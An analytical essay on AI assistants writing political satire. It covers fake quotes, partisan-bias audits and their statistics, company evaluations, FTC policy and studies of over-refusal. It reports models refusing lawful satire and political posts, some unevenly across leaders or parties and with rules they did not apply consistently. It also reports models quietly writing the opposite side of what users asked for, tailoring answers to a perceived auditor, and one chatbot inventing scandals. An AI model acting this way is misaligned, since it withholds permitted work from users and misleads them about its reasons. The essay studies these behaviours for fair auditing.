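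The most joke-like of the midterm fakes had Trump calling his vice president "Judas Disloyal Vance". Lead Stories fact-checked it in *Trump Did NOT Make Post Calling JD Vance 'Judas Disloyal Vance'* (2026), which is understandable, since Trump often gives nicknames to people who annoy him. This is a problem for a rule that relies on exaggeration, because an insult that would be an obvious joke from one politician may be believable from another. An assistant therefore has to exaggerate relative to how that politician really talks. A fake promise that stairlifts will only go down is safer than an invented rude name, because no politician would make that promise.

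### Thinking worse of the politician

People can believe a quote is real without thinking much worse of its supposed speaker. The Warren experiment measured both. People who had seen the deepfake scandal rated her about 4.5 points lower on a 0-to-100 "feeling thermometer" than those who had seen no scandal, according to Nieman Lab. The deepfake's effect was 2.9 points larger than the written version's, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. By subtraction, the written scandal lowered her rating by only about 1.6 points, even though more than 40 per cent of its readers thought it was probably real. The deepfake did no significantly greater damage than an ordinary attack advertisement.

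Michael Hameleers and colleagues found the reverse pattern, in which people disbelieved a fake but still rated the politician lower. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes their experiment with more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. One deepfake showed Nancy Pelosi, a Democratic leader, sympathising with the people who stormed the Capitol. Another showed Sybrand Buma, a moderate Dutch Christian Democrat, giving an extreme anti-immigrant speech.

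In both countries, people found the fakes much less believable than genuine speeches, but their opinions of the politicians fell anyway. The drop was largest among people who had supported them. A fact-check made people believe the videos even less but didn't restore their opinions of the politicians. Participants answered questions three times over about a week, and by the end the drop in opinion had largely faded.

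Clark and Lewandowsky's results support the same conclusion. People who had seen the warning and the fake confession rated John Carter about 1.3 points less suitable for public office, on a seven-point scale, than people who couldn't hear the confession.

I don't think this is a strong argument against satire, although it is awkward for anyone who thinks a label solves the problem. Satirists want people to think worse of their targets. If a pensioner laughs at the stairlift line and ends up liking Candidate A less, the joke has worked and nobody has been deceived about what Candidate A said. A fair criticism of pension policy could produce the same drop in a survey as a false accusation that still affects opinion after a correction, and researchers can't tell the two apart with a feeling thermometer. The Pelosi video was unfair because it gave people a false reason to dislike her.

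### Voting differently

None of these experiments recorded how anyone voted, and a drop of a few points in a candidate's thermometer rating is not the same as lost votes. Many people who come to like a candidate slightly less will still prefer that candidate to the alternative, and others never intended to vote for the candidate.

Because the effect that Hameleers and colleagues observed faded, a fake that appears months before an election is less likely to affect votes. One that appears on the Friday before a Sunday vote still could, because people would vote before the effect wore off. That fits the argument for an election window, but the researchers tested videos in a survey, not written quotes in the last days of a campaign. They also found that the Pelosi video changed Americans' opinions of her but didn't make them more sympathetic to the Capitol riot.

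Believing an invented quote can affect votes much more directly when the quote is about the election itself. For example, people who believe a fake quote announcing Candidate A's withdrawal may not vote for the candidate, even if they like the candidate as much as ever.

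## Are politicians of different parties treated alike?

Suppose a user asks for the mock speech about inland beaches, with Candidate A as the target, and gets a savage one. Another asks for the same speech about Candidate B, who leads the rival party, and gets a polite refusal. Neither user can detect the unequal treatment, because each sees only one answer.

An assistant that refuses to write jokes about Candidate B spares that politician some ridicule, so Candidate B's critics have reason to complain. Refusing to write flattering material, such as a campaign speech, hurts the politician instead. Studies of political bias count both kinds of refusal, so a higher refusal rate for one party can mean favour or disfavour, depending on what the researchers asked for.

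### How a paired-prompt audit works

A paired-prompt audit tests for uneven treatment by sending a model the same request twice and changing only the politician, party or viewpoint. For satire, an auditor would first pair politicians from different parties who hold similar offices and are about equally famous, because a prime minister and an opposition councillor differ in much more than party. One pair isn't enough, because any difference in the model's responses might come from something peculiar to one of the politicians. Twenty or thirty pairs from the same two parties would give much better evidence of how the model treats the parties.

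The wording has to be identical apart from the name, and the premise has to suit both politicians. A joke about a bus budget is a poor test if only one of them has ever mentioned buses. The auditor should also include doubtful requests, such as the deadpan news parody, because uneven treatment can most easily appear where the rules leave the model some discretion. An assistant that writes every beach speech and refuses every fake post will show no gap on either, even if it treats the parties differently on doubtful requests.

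A model's output is partly random, so the same request can succeed once and fail the next time. The auditor therefore sends each request several times, always in a new conversation, and finishes within a few days because the company might change the system prompt.

Finally, whoever grades the answers shouldn't know which party each one concerns. In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) used a program to detect refusals in answers about Joe Biden and Donald Trump, and it was more likely to label answers about Trump as refusals. They replaced the names with "A" and "B" before grading because they could otherwise mistake the program's bias for bias in the models. Hiding the target is harder with satire, because a catchphrase or a famous scandal can identify a politician whose name is missing.

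### When both speeches arrive but only one bites

An assistant can also write both speeches and still favour someone. Candidate A's might include this line:

> "I am moving the coast inland because I have run out of towns that haven't met me."

Candidate B's might include this one:

> "I am moving the coast inland because, if I have a fault, it is that I care too much about families."

Both speeches are absurd, but the first makes fun of Candidate A, while the second is close to Candidate B's own campaign message with some references to the sea added. An audit that only counts refusals would miss this difference.

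Graders could catch this by reading the two speeches side by side, with the names removed, and deciding which is harder on its subject. The auditor would want graders from both parties, because people tend to find jokes about the other side funnier. Length is easier to measure, but it is a poor test for comedy because the shorter speech may well be crueller.

Partial refusals need their own category. An assistant might use Candidate A's real name but give Candidate B a fictional one, or add a disclaimer only to Candidate B's speech. Neither is an outright refusal, but both favor Candidate B.

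### What Anthropic tests

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) covers the largest test that a company has described in detail. The test used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, mainly from American politics. The two prompts in each pair asked for help from opposing viewpoints, such as Democratic and Republican positions on healthcare. The tasks included persuasive essays, analysis and humour (prompts like "tell me a funny story").

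Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two answers in each pair were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence, which Anthropic calls even-handedness. The scores were 97 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 95 for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4. Llama 4 also refused most often, in 9 per cent of cases, compared with 5 per cent for Opus 4.1, 3 per cent for Sonnet 4.5 and almost none for Grok 4.

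These scores are less precise than they look. According to the code page for the test, Anthropic's *political-neutrality-eval*, the grader gives each pair a probability of being even-handed, and any pair above 0.5 passes. A score of 95 per cent means that 19 pairs in 20 passed, and a pair that barely passed counts as much as a perfectly matched one.

Claude might be biased when grading Claude, so Anthropic repeated the grading with other models. GPT-5 agreed with Sonnet 4.5 on 92 per cent of individual judgements of even-handedness, and Opus 4.1 on 94 per cent. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed with one another only 85 per cent of the time. The models therefore grade consistently, but models trained on much the same text could miss the same biases.

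The pairs on which the graders disagreed are the most useful for satire. According to the 250-prompt appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer was pleasant and neutral but never did the task, or in which both answers were helpful but one was clearly more persuasive. Sonnet 4.5 failed such pairs. A grader as lenient as GPT-5 might well pass the two lines about moving the coast.

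Anthropic acknowledges that its test covers one prompt and one answer at a time, gives every topic equal weight, and did not run the models under identical conditions. For example, Claude, Grok and Llama had their system prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none. Anthropic also measured how often answers acknowledged opposing views, and later corrected Sonnet 4.5's figure from 28 to 35 per cent. That measure is almost useless for satire, because a mock speech usually shouldn't acknowledge opposing views.

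A bigger problem is that one overall score can hide failures on jokes. If humour was one of nine equally common tasks, it accounted for about 150 pairs. A model could fail a fifth of those and lose only about two points overall.

Anthropic runs tests of this kind before each model launch. In April 2026 it reported 95 per cent for Opus 4.7 and 96 per cent for Sonnet 4.6, nearly the same as for the previous autumn's models.

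### What OpenAI tests

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics. OpenAI wrote five questions on each topic, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative, and had a model grade the answers for five kinds of bias:

- User invalidation, which means dismissing the user's viewpoint, for instance by putting the user's words in scare quotes.
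- User escalation, which means repeating and amplifying the user's political stance.
- Personal political expression, in which the model presents a political opinion as its own.
- Asymmetric coverage, in which the model leaves out legitimate views although the user didn't ask for only one side.
- Political refusals, in which the model declines a political request without a valid reason under the Model Spec.

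The GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent better than their predecessors, and political refusals were rare. Strongly worded liberal questions reduced the objectivity of the answers more than strongly worded conservative ones did. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. But that total includes responses about recipes and homework, so the estimate is little evidence of how ChatGPT answers questions about politicians.

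OpenAI counts a refusal as political bias only if the company's rules don't justify it, so its definition can miss unequal treatment in satire. Suppose the rules give a model a defensible reason to decline any news parody, but it declines those about Candidate B and writes those about Candidate A. Each refusal is defensible, so the bias is visible only when the model's responses to requests about the two candidates are compared.

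The ban on escalation is also a poor fit for satire. A user who can't stand Candidate A and asks for a mock speech wants the model to make that dislike funnier, which is fairly close to OpenAI's description of escalation. OpenAI's published examples are questions about immigration and family values, so they don't show how a grader would treat such a speech.

Both companies mostly test how their assistants handle political viewpoints, which is a different task from writing jokes about named people. Anthropic has trained Claude to answer so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal. That is a sensible aim for an essay on healthcare, but a mock speech about one candidate will look partisan even if the assistant is fair, so readers can only judge fairness in satire by comparing many speeches about many politicians.

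### Named politicians in 2024

No published audit seems to compare how assistants respond to the same satire request about matched politicians from different parties. The closest work on named politicians is from 2024 and covers models that are now obsolete.

In *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (2024), Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues tested 13 models on requests for false election stories. Part of their DisElect test set concerned 50 British members of Parliament: 20 Labour, 20 Conservative and ten from other parties, with equal numbers of men and women. They used the same 20 prompts for each MP, asking for news reports and tweets about invented events, such as an arrest for drug possession or an investigation for colluding with China.

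Most of the models rarely refused. Only Llama 2, Gemma and Gemini 1.0 Pro refused fairly often, and all three did so more for Labour MPs than for Conservatives and more for women than for men. On average, they refused most often for female Labour MPs and least often for male Conservatives. They also refused much more often when asked to write as a right-wing citizen than as a left-wing one.

The two groups of MPs have equal numbers of men and women, but one group may still be more famous or more prone to scandal. The Conservatives were also in government when all three models came out, so the models may have treated ministers and their colleagues as more acceptable targets for satire than the opposition.

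Potter and colleagues found a similar tilt in the United States, where the left was in power. They asked 18 models about the good and bad effects of Biden's and Trump's policies on 45 topics, asking each question ten times. The models refused 35.6 per cent of questions about the bad effects of Biden's policies, but only 16.9 per cent of those about Trump's. For good effects, they refused 15.8 per cent of questions about Biden's policies and 21.0 per cent about Trump's. A lean to the left is the simpler explanation for both the British and American results. If the models had favoured the opposition, as the British results might suggest, they would have refused more questions about the bad effects of Trump's policies than of Biden's.

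When the models did answer, the length of their answers also differed by politician. They averaged 165 words on the harm done by Trump's policies and 144 on the harm done by Biden's, but wrote more about the benefits of Biden's policies than of Trump's. A count of refusals misses this milder form of bias.

Refusals could also depend on the candidate in less predictable ways. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) used answers from LLMs that researchers had collected during the 2024 campaign. Claude 3 Haiku declined to predict how many voters would view Kamala Harris favourably, on the grounds that it avoided partisan predictions, but it answered the same question about Trump.

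None of these tests involved satire, and a model that won't invent a drug arrest for a Labour MP might still write that MP a satirical speech about inland beaches. But the results show that the politician's name alone can affect whether a model answers, which is reason enough to run the missing audit on current models.

### The same joke about different people

*Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (Kim, Son and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study on humour itself. They wrote 80 templates for joke requests, each with a speaker and a target, and swapped the two. One template asked for a joke in which the speaker attacks the target for being stupid. The 33 identities they used covered categories such as race, religion, wealth and profession, but did not include parties or named politicians.

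The largest gap in refusals was between jokes about poor people and jokes about wealthy people. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused jokes by a wealthy person about a poor one 67.5 percentage points more often than the reverse. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-Reasoner and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite also refused them more often, by 27.5 to 61.3 points. Grok 4 refused the two at nearly the same rate, but its refusal rates for white people joking about Black people and the reverse differed by 25 points.

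Comedians call this the difference between punching down and punching up, and many people would defend it. The distinction is harder to apply to politicians. A cabinet minister who grew up poor now holds power, but a model that reacts to identity could still go easy on the minister for reasons unrelated to politics.

Models that are more careful with jokes about women could treat parties differently without reacting to party. Four of the five models refused jokes by men about women far more often than the reverse, with gaps between 21 and 39 points. If Candidate B's party has many more women in senior posts, its politicians might get more protection for this reason alone. An auditor who matched the politicians by sex would find no bias by party, but users would still find it easier to get jokes about Candidate A's colleagues.

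The researchers also recorded how the models refused. When a white speaker joked about a Black target, GPT-4o refused outright in 62.7 per cent of cases. When a Black speaker joked about a white target, it refused outright in only 25 per cent and offered a different joke in another 47.5 per cent. A satirist may still find a milder joke useful, unlike a flat refusal.

### Who is asking

An audit that varies only the target of the satire can't show whether a model also adjusts its answers to the user. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models survey questions and changed only what the asker said about themselves. When the asker said nothing, the models answered more like Democrats than Republicans on 70 to 77 per cent of the 500 most partisan questions. When the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican,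 that share dropped by 28 to 62 points. Claiming to be a progressive Democrat raised it by only 10 to 17 points, partly because there was less room to rise.

The models seem to have identified who was testing them. When asked to describe the person behind the unlabelled questions, they nearly always named a researcher, pollster or academic, and they usually predicted that this person would want the Democratic answer. An auditor who makes neutral requests for mock speeches may therefore see how an assistant responds to academics, and learn less about how it responds to a user who has just complained at length about Candidate A.

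*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) tested this with longer conversations. In 7,500 scripted chats with six assistants, the user revealed a randomly chosen political identity in small talk, asked a question, and pressed twice for a direct answer. Unlike most earlier studies, Timoneda counted answers that took no position as refusals.

On abortion, GPT's answers matched the user's views, while Google's Gemma refused everyone. Claude took a position for 35 per cent of strongly conservative users and almost nobody else, though it didn't adopt their views. Grok 4.3 agreed with conservatives but gave liberals centrist answers, whereas the older Grok 3 had accommodated both. The average position of Grok's answers hardly changed between the two versions, so a single bias score would have missed the difference.

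Averages could mislead in the same way with satire. An assistant might write vicious speeches about each of two candidates for the other's supporters, and tame ones otherwise. Averaged over all users, it would treat the two candidates equally. But users would struggle to get a good joke about their own side, and political satire would be poorer if people only laughed at their opponents. A proper audit would vary the user's politics as well as the target's party.

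### How large a gap has to be

In this made-up example, an auditor asks an assistant for 200 news parodies about each party's politicians. The assistant refuses 24 (12 per cent) about Candidate A's party and 12 (6 per cent) about Candidate B's. A gap of 6 percentage points is the sort of result news outlets would report.

Some of that gap could be luck, because a second round of requests would produce slightly different counts. The usual way to express this is a 95 per cent interval, a range calculated by a method that would contain the true gap in about 95 audits out of 100. It depends on the standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary from one audit to the next:

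√(0.12 × 0.88 ÷ 200 + 0.06 × 0.94 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.028, or 2.8 points

Multiplying the unrounded figure by 1.96 gives a margin of about 5.6 points either side, so the interval runs from about 0.4 to 11.6 points and barely excludes zero. The assistant probably refuses more often for Candidate A's party, but the true gap could be anywhere from trivial to large.

With 50 requests per party and the same percentages, the assistant has refused six parodies for one party and three for the other. The interval for the difference runs from about −5 to 17 percentage points, which includes zero, so the result is compatible with equal treatment and even with a small bias in the opposite direction. The refusal rate for one party is double the other's at both sample sizes, so a newspaper could print "twice as likely to refuse" in either case.

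This calculation treats the two sets of requests as unrelated, which throws away the main advantage of matching them. Some requests are risky whoever they are about. If the assistant refuses a parody for both politicians in a pair, that refusal reveals something about the request and nothing about party. Only the pairs with different outcomes help to separate the parties. The 200 pairs might look like this:

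| | Refused for Candidate B's party | Written for Candidate B's party |
|---|---|---|
| Refused for Candidate A's party | 10 | 14 |
| Written for Candidate A's party | 2 | 174 |

The totals are still 24 and 12, but the comparison now depends on the 16 pairs whose two results differ, which split 14 to 2. If party made no difference, each of those pairs would be equally likely to fall either way, and a split at least this lopsided would occur only about four times in a thousand. This is McNemar's test, and the corresponding interval for the gap is narrower, at roughly 2.2 to 9.8 points.

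An audit can be too small to show a difference between parties even when its prompts are paired. With 50 pairs, six refusals for one party and three for the other, at most three refusals can overlap, which would leave three pairs that differ, all in the same direction. Even if the assistant treated the parties alike, three differing pairs would all go the same way a quarter of the time.

Repeated runs cause a different problem. If the auditor used 20 pairs of politicians and sent each request ten times, they would have 200 answers per party but only 20 independent comparisons. One politician whose name triggers a filter could produce ten refusals, which would account for 5 of the 6 percentage points. The auditor should average the repeats for each pair before comparing the parties.

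Only a very large audit can reliably detect a small gap between parties. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between refusal rates of 8 and 6 per cent, an auditor without matched pairs would need about 2,500 requests per party. Making many comparisons can also produce false findings. An auditor who checks six assistants for party gaps on five measures makes 30 comparisons, and one or two of those will probably look significant by chance.

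### What equal treatment would mean

Even a perfect statistical audit can't settle whether an assistant treats politicians fairly, because real politicians always differ in more than party. Suppose Candidate B has been convicted of fraud and Candidate A has done nothing comparable. A good satirist would be much harder on Candidate B, so an assistant that writes equally gentle speeches for both is favouring Candidate B.

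Prominence also makes it harder to compare how the parties are treated. Models' training data contains far more about famous politicians, so they can make jokes about a president's habits but may have only a job title to work with for a county treasurer. The treasurer's speech will be blander whatever the party. Obscurity doesn't always protect people, though. When New York reporters tested Meta's chatbot in 2024, it invented scandals about obscure state lawmakers but not about nationally known ones.

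Differences in speaking style are the hardest to handle, at least for anyone who wants assistants to help only when a joke is unmistakable. Readers may believe an invented outrageous insult if the politician is known for making them. An assistant that applies the same test of believability to everyone will therefore write such an insult for a mild-mannered politician but rewrite it for an outspoken one. If outspoken politicians are more common in one party, the assistant will refuse or rewrite more quotes from that party, which will look like bias in a simple audit. The assistant could avoid this gap only by relaxing its standard for the politicians whose fake quotes are most likely to fool people.

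It makes more sense to ask whether the assistant applies the same rule to both parties than whether it refuses equally often for each. An auditor can test this with invented politicians. If two made-up senators have identical biographies, but one is labelled Democrat and the other Republican, any difference in how the assistant treats them is hard to excuse. However, the instruction in Claude's app concerns real, named public figures, so it wouldn't apply to an imaginary senator. An audit would need invented politicians to isolate the effect of party and real ones to find out what users actually get.

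A blanket refusal is fair only if the model applies it consistently, so that everyone gets the same answer. The three models that refused most in the DisElect test refused unevenly. Claude's looser instruction to "avoid" creative writing about public figures leaves even more room for exceptions that happen to favour one side.

### Pressure from Washington

American companies also have a political reason to care about these numbers. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order against "woke AI" in federal procurement. Fortune (2025) cited the order as background to Anthropic's November test, along with accusations against the company by David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI. OpenAI had published its own test a month earlier. The timing suggests the order may have influenced these tests, but Anthropic had been reporting bias assessments since February 2025 and training Claude for even-handedness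 since early 2024, so the order can't have started that work.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection law, then proposed going beyond procurement. On 1 July 2026, after a 2–0 vote, it published a draft policy statement under which a company could be deceiving consumers if it distorts its system's output for undisclosed ideological purposes (FTC 2026). According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), the FTC reasons that consumers expect truthful answers, and its examples include a company that secretly trains a model to distort its replies to factual questions.

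The FTC's wider theory covers steering a model towards goals that users didn't ask for and wouldn't expect, so it could apply to satire even though users who request a mock speech don't expect it to be true. A company that secretly trained its assistant to write biting speeches about one party and flattering ones about the other would fit that description rather well. A company that published its rule on satire and applied it to everyone would have a good defence, because the FTC objects to hidden objectives.

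Companies have more to fear from the vaguer parts. Rozen and Godoy (2026) reported for Reuters, in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law*, that the FTC suggested training chatbots to avoid discriminating against particular groups might break the law. Officials could disagree about whether the gaps Kim and colleagues measured, with more protection for poor or disabled people than for wealthy or able-bodied ones, reflect ordinary decency or ideology.

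The FTC's proposal drew more than 300 comments, most of them critical, according to CyberScoop's *The FTC wants to regulate AI for ideological bias*. America First Legal, a conservative group, urged the FTC to adopt it in full, arguing that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models present progressive values as neutral truth. Researchers at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that the FTC was judging political slant as if it were a health claim on a dietary supplement. Critics on the left and right warned that this administration or a later one could use the policy to make AI systems reflect its views.

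CyberScoop also noticed an imbalance in the draft. Anthropic, which has clashed with the administration, appears more than half a dozen times in the footnotes, often as an example of bias. The draft does not mention Elon Musk, who has openly intervened when he disliked Grok's answers. An auditor who picked examples this way would fail the first requirement of a paired test.

Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, argue that the government may not make itself the judge of what is true. The objection is even stronger for satire, because satirists most want to mock the people in government. A president's appointees would decide whether an assistant makes too many jokes about the president. The legal blog Inside Privacy (2026) reports that the FTC's examples of suspect conduct include changing a model's output in response to political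 pressure, but the proposal would presumably lead nervous companies to do this.

The FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version by autumn 2026, but even a draft can influence companies. A company that fears an accusation of bias could spend months auditing its assistant's jokes, pair by pair, and still have to defend a two-point gap. It could instead tell the assistant not to joke about politicians of any party, which is much cheaper and, if the model complies, leaves no gap to explain.

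## What blanket refusal costs

A company that tells its assistant not to joke about politicians of any party avoids an audit, but its users lose the satire they wanted. That loss is hard to measure because there is no record of the jokes that were never written. Researchers have counted how often models refuse political requests and asked people how funny AI-written satire is, but nobody seems to have studied what users do after a refusal.

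The counts show who gets refused when companies make their models cautious about politics. They don't measure a blanket refusal, because they come from models that refuse some requests and grant others.

### Limericks about kings and presidents

The closest test is the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (July 2026). The Board is an independent body that rules on what people may post on Meta's platforms. In March 2026 it sent seven requests to ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. One asked for a protest flyer criticising a target, another asked for a limerick satirising it, three asked for yes-or-no opinions, and two involved violence.

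In each of ten places, the Board's targets were a named leader, an office such as the presidency, a governing institution and the government as a whole. Five of the places (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States) have no such laws or rarely enforce them. With five repeats of each request, the Board collected 13,524 answers. It counted a limerick as a refusal if it contained no criticism, so a model couldn't pass by writing praise.

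The models refused 14 per cent of requests for flyers and limericks about the permissive places and 34 per cent of those about the restrictive ones. After adjusting for differences between models, places and targets, the Board estimated that the odds of refusal were 8.6 times as high for the restrictive places. The 95 per cent interval is 2.75 to 27.1, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

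The models behind these averages differed widely. Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash refused none of these requests. Gemini 3 Pro refused 1 per cent of requests about the permissive places and 30 per cent of those about the restrictive ones. The same figures were 0 and 30 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick, and 16 and 59 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5.2 refused requests about the two groups at about the same rate, 23 and 24 per cent. Claude Opus 4.1 refused often for nearly every place, including 47.5 per cent of requests about Chile, Japan, the UK and the US, and 82.5 per cent of those about Taiwan. It produced about two-fifths of all refusals in the permissive group.

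Some models justified refusals with rules that they didn't apply to every leader. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused four of five flyers about President Erdoğan of Turkey, once explaining that its rule covered "any political figure, regardless of country", but it wrote all five flyers about Donald Trump and all five about King Charles. Gemini 3 Pro refused three of five flyers about Xi Jinping, in one case saying that it doesn't criticise specific world leaders, but it wrote every flyer about Trump, King Charles and the president of Taiwan.

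The Board warns that a model's stated reasons for refusing do not reliably show why it refused. But users have no other explanation, and someone who believes those reasons will conclude that asking about a different leader is pointless.

The cause is unclear. Suzor, who sits on the Board and helped lead the research, suggests in *An Export We Don't Want* that inadequate checking by the companies could explain many of the results without any deliberate censorship. Tang (2026) reports in *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* that the Associated Press asked several of the companies about the study and got no immediate reply.

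### What the limericks reveal about invented quotes

Two of the Board's seven requests were for satire. One was for a plain limerick, which is ordinary ridicule and counts towards the 14 and 34 per cent. The other was for a satirical limerick "depicting or endorsing violence" against the target. The Board grouped this with a request to justify violence, and the models refused the two requests 94 per cent of the time for the permissive places and 92 per cent for the restrictive ones. Grok 4 Fast wrote the violent limerick most often, 35 per cent of the time.

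How an assistant handles requests for the violent limericks is almost no help in predicting how it will handle a request for a speech about inland beaches. A company can reasonably decline to endorse an attack on a real person and still allow jokes about that person's policies.

The plain limerick is a better guide, and the results for it are mildly encouraging. Models generally refused flyers more often than limericks, so the refusal rates for limericks alone must be below the two averages. But a limerick mocks a leader in the poet's voice, and none of the seven requests asked a model to invent a quote from a leader. If a model had a specific rule about fictional quotes, it would not have applied to these requests.

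The test conditions also made compliance more likely. The Oversight Board used the models through cloud services, turned off the optional content filters, and used a system prompt to tell every model to follow the user's instructions exactly. The system prompt in Claude's app discourages this kind of writing, so people using the app may well get more refusals than the Board did.

### Arguments are easier to get than posts

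The Future of Free Speech (2025), a think tank at Vanderbilt University, tested eight models on controversial but lawful requests. Its October report covers 64 prompts per model, on subjects such as transgender athletes, reparations and whether Taiwan is a sovereign state. The researchers asked for the arguments behind a position in 24 prompts and for a Facebook post promoting one in the other 40. They counted an answer as a refusal if it contradicted the request, but not if it fulfilled the request and added counterarguments.

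| Company and model | Refused arguments | Refused posts | Refused overall | Overall, February 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, Qwen3-235B-A22B | 25% | 60% | 47% | – |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 42% | 27% | 64% |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | 0% | 32% | 20% | 29% |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 21% | 20% | 20% | – |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 15% | 9% | 54% |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 0% | 7% | 5% | – |
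| Mistral AI, Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0% | 7% | 5% | – |
| xAI, Grok 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | – |

Only the two Chinese models refused to supply arguments, always on subjects that are sensitive in China. Most of the other models explained a view when asked but sometimes refused to write it up as a post for publication. Satire is more like the posts, since the user wants something to publish that takes a side. But the posts were serious, and nobody asked for a joke or an invented quote.

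Refusals had fallen from 54 to 9 per cent overall in 18 months. In February 2024 Anthropic's model turned down every Facebook post, and Google's turned down two-thirds of them. The researchers added prompts between the two rounds, so the comparison isn't exact, but the added prompts are unlikely to explain so large a fall. Google evidently came to regard many of the earlier refusals as unnecessary.

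Counting refusals can still miss cases where a model responds but doesn't write what the user asked for. In a companion study for The Future of Free Speech (2025), Kevin Greene and Jacob Shapiro of Princeton turned 50 news headlines into 264 opinion questions and asked four models to write posts on both sides of each. No model refused any request, but when asked for posts answering "no", GPT-4o and DeepSeek's V3 wrote posts answering "yes" 22 per cent of the time. For example, when asked for a post against funding public broadcasting, DeepSeek wrote one defending it. The program that sorted the posts was right about 89 per cent of the time, so some of these reversals may be sorting errors. But the same program found far fewer reversals from Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which suggests that most are real.

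A satirist could run into the same problem when asking for a mock speech and getting one that is oddly kind to its target. A user who reads the speech will at least notice, but a business that publishes the output automatically may not.

The companies have since replaced the models in both studies. SpeechMap, a volunteer project that tracks how models handle requests for controversial speech, has somewhat newer figures. Of 19 AI developers, it ranks xAI first, Mistral second, Google seventh, OpenAI 16th and Anthropic 18th. No comparable results seem to exist for the models released in autumn 2026.

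Refusal rates can also change without a new model. Grok 4 Fast scored about 78 per cent on SpeechMap's test, where a higher score means fewer refusals. xAI then rewrote a system prompt, and the score for one version rose to 97.9 per cent. A few sentences can apparently remove most of a model's refusals and could presumably add them too, so any estimate of the harm from refusing goes out of date quite quickly.

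### How funny the missing jokes would be

How much people lose when an AI refuses to write satire depends partly on how good that satire would be. *How funny is ChatGPT?* (Gorenz and Schwarz, 2024) gave GPT-3.5, the model behind the free ChatGPT of the time, 50 headlines from *The Onion* and asked for 20 more in the same style. Then 217 students rated a mixture of real and imitation headlines for funniness from 0 to 6, without knowing which was which. *The Onion* averaged 2.49 and ChatGPT 2.37, a difference small enough to be chance. The students' favourite was ChatGPT's "Local Man Discovers New Emotion, Still Can't Describe It Properly".

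That result slightly overstates ChatGPT's performance, because more students preferred *The Onion*'s headlines overall (49 per cent, against 37 per cent for ChatGPT's). The researchers used only local-news headlines because the model lacked information about recent events, so they didn't test political satire. In *Getting Serious about Humor* (2024), judges rated satirical headlines from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 significantly less funny than *The Onion*'s. All these models are obsolete, and newer ones are probably better, but neither study shows by how much.

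Averages may also be the wrong thing to compare. *The Onion* accepts 16 of the about 600 headlines its writers come up with each week, according to *Reverse-Engineering Satire, or "Paper on Computational Humor Accepted Despite Making Serious Advances"*. Much of its quality therefore comes from throwing headlines away. *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (2026), which describes an entry in a joke-writing contest, similarly argues that producing candidate jokes with AI keeps getting easier, but picking the ones an audience will like is still hard.

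Results for memes fit this too. Live Science's *AI creates better and funnier memes than people, study shows* describes an experiment in which GPT-4o's memes were funnier than people's on average, but people made the best ones. An assistant seems most useful for supplying decent drafts to someone with enough taste to discard most of them. Taste varies, though, and when three judges compared 60 pairs of jokes in *HumorGen* (2026), all three picked the same winner in only 31.7 per cent.

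Some of the jokes that refusal prevents would be no loss, since *Engagement Undermines Safety* reports that AI-written satire tends to add stereotypes. Readers may also enjoy a joke less if they know an AI wrote it. The University of Michigan's *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* (2026) describes research in which people judged AI-assisted writing less authentic and less enjoyable even when the text was identical. Gorenz and Schwarz's students didn't know that a machine had written half the headlines, and they might have judged those headlines more harshly if they had.

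### Who goes without

Professional comedians would lose the least from a blanket refusal. News Machines' *Taking a hard line against AI* reports that *The Onion* firmly opposes AI and relies on its own writers and a 120-page style guide, so its next issue would be unaffected if every assistant refused to invent quotes.

Amateurs lose much more from refusal. In another part of their study, Gorenz and Schwarz gave 105 ordinary Americans and ChatGPT the same comic tasks, and 200 other people rated the results. ChatGPT beat 63 per cent of the human writers at filling in the blanks of a joke, 73 per cent at inventing silly meanings for acronyms, and 87 per cent at comic insults, the closest of the three to political satire. Someone who is angry about the bus service and has never written a joke could probably get a better speech for Candidate A from an old version of ChatGPT than by writing it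 alone.

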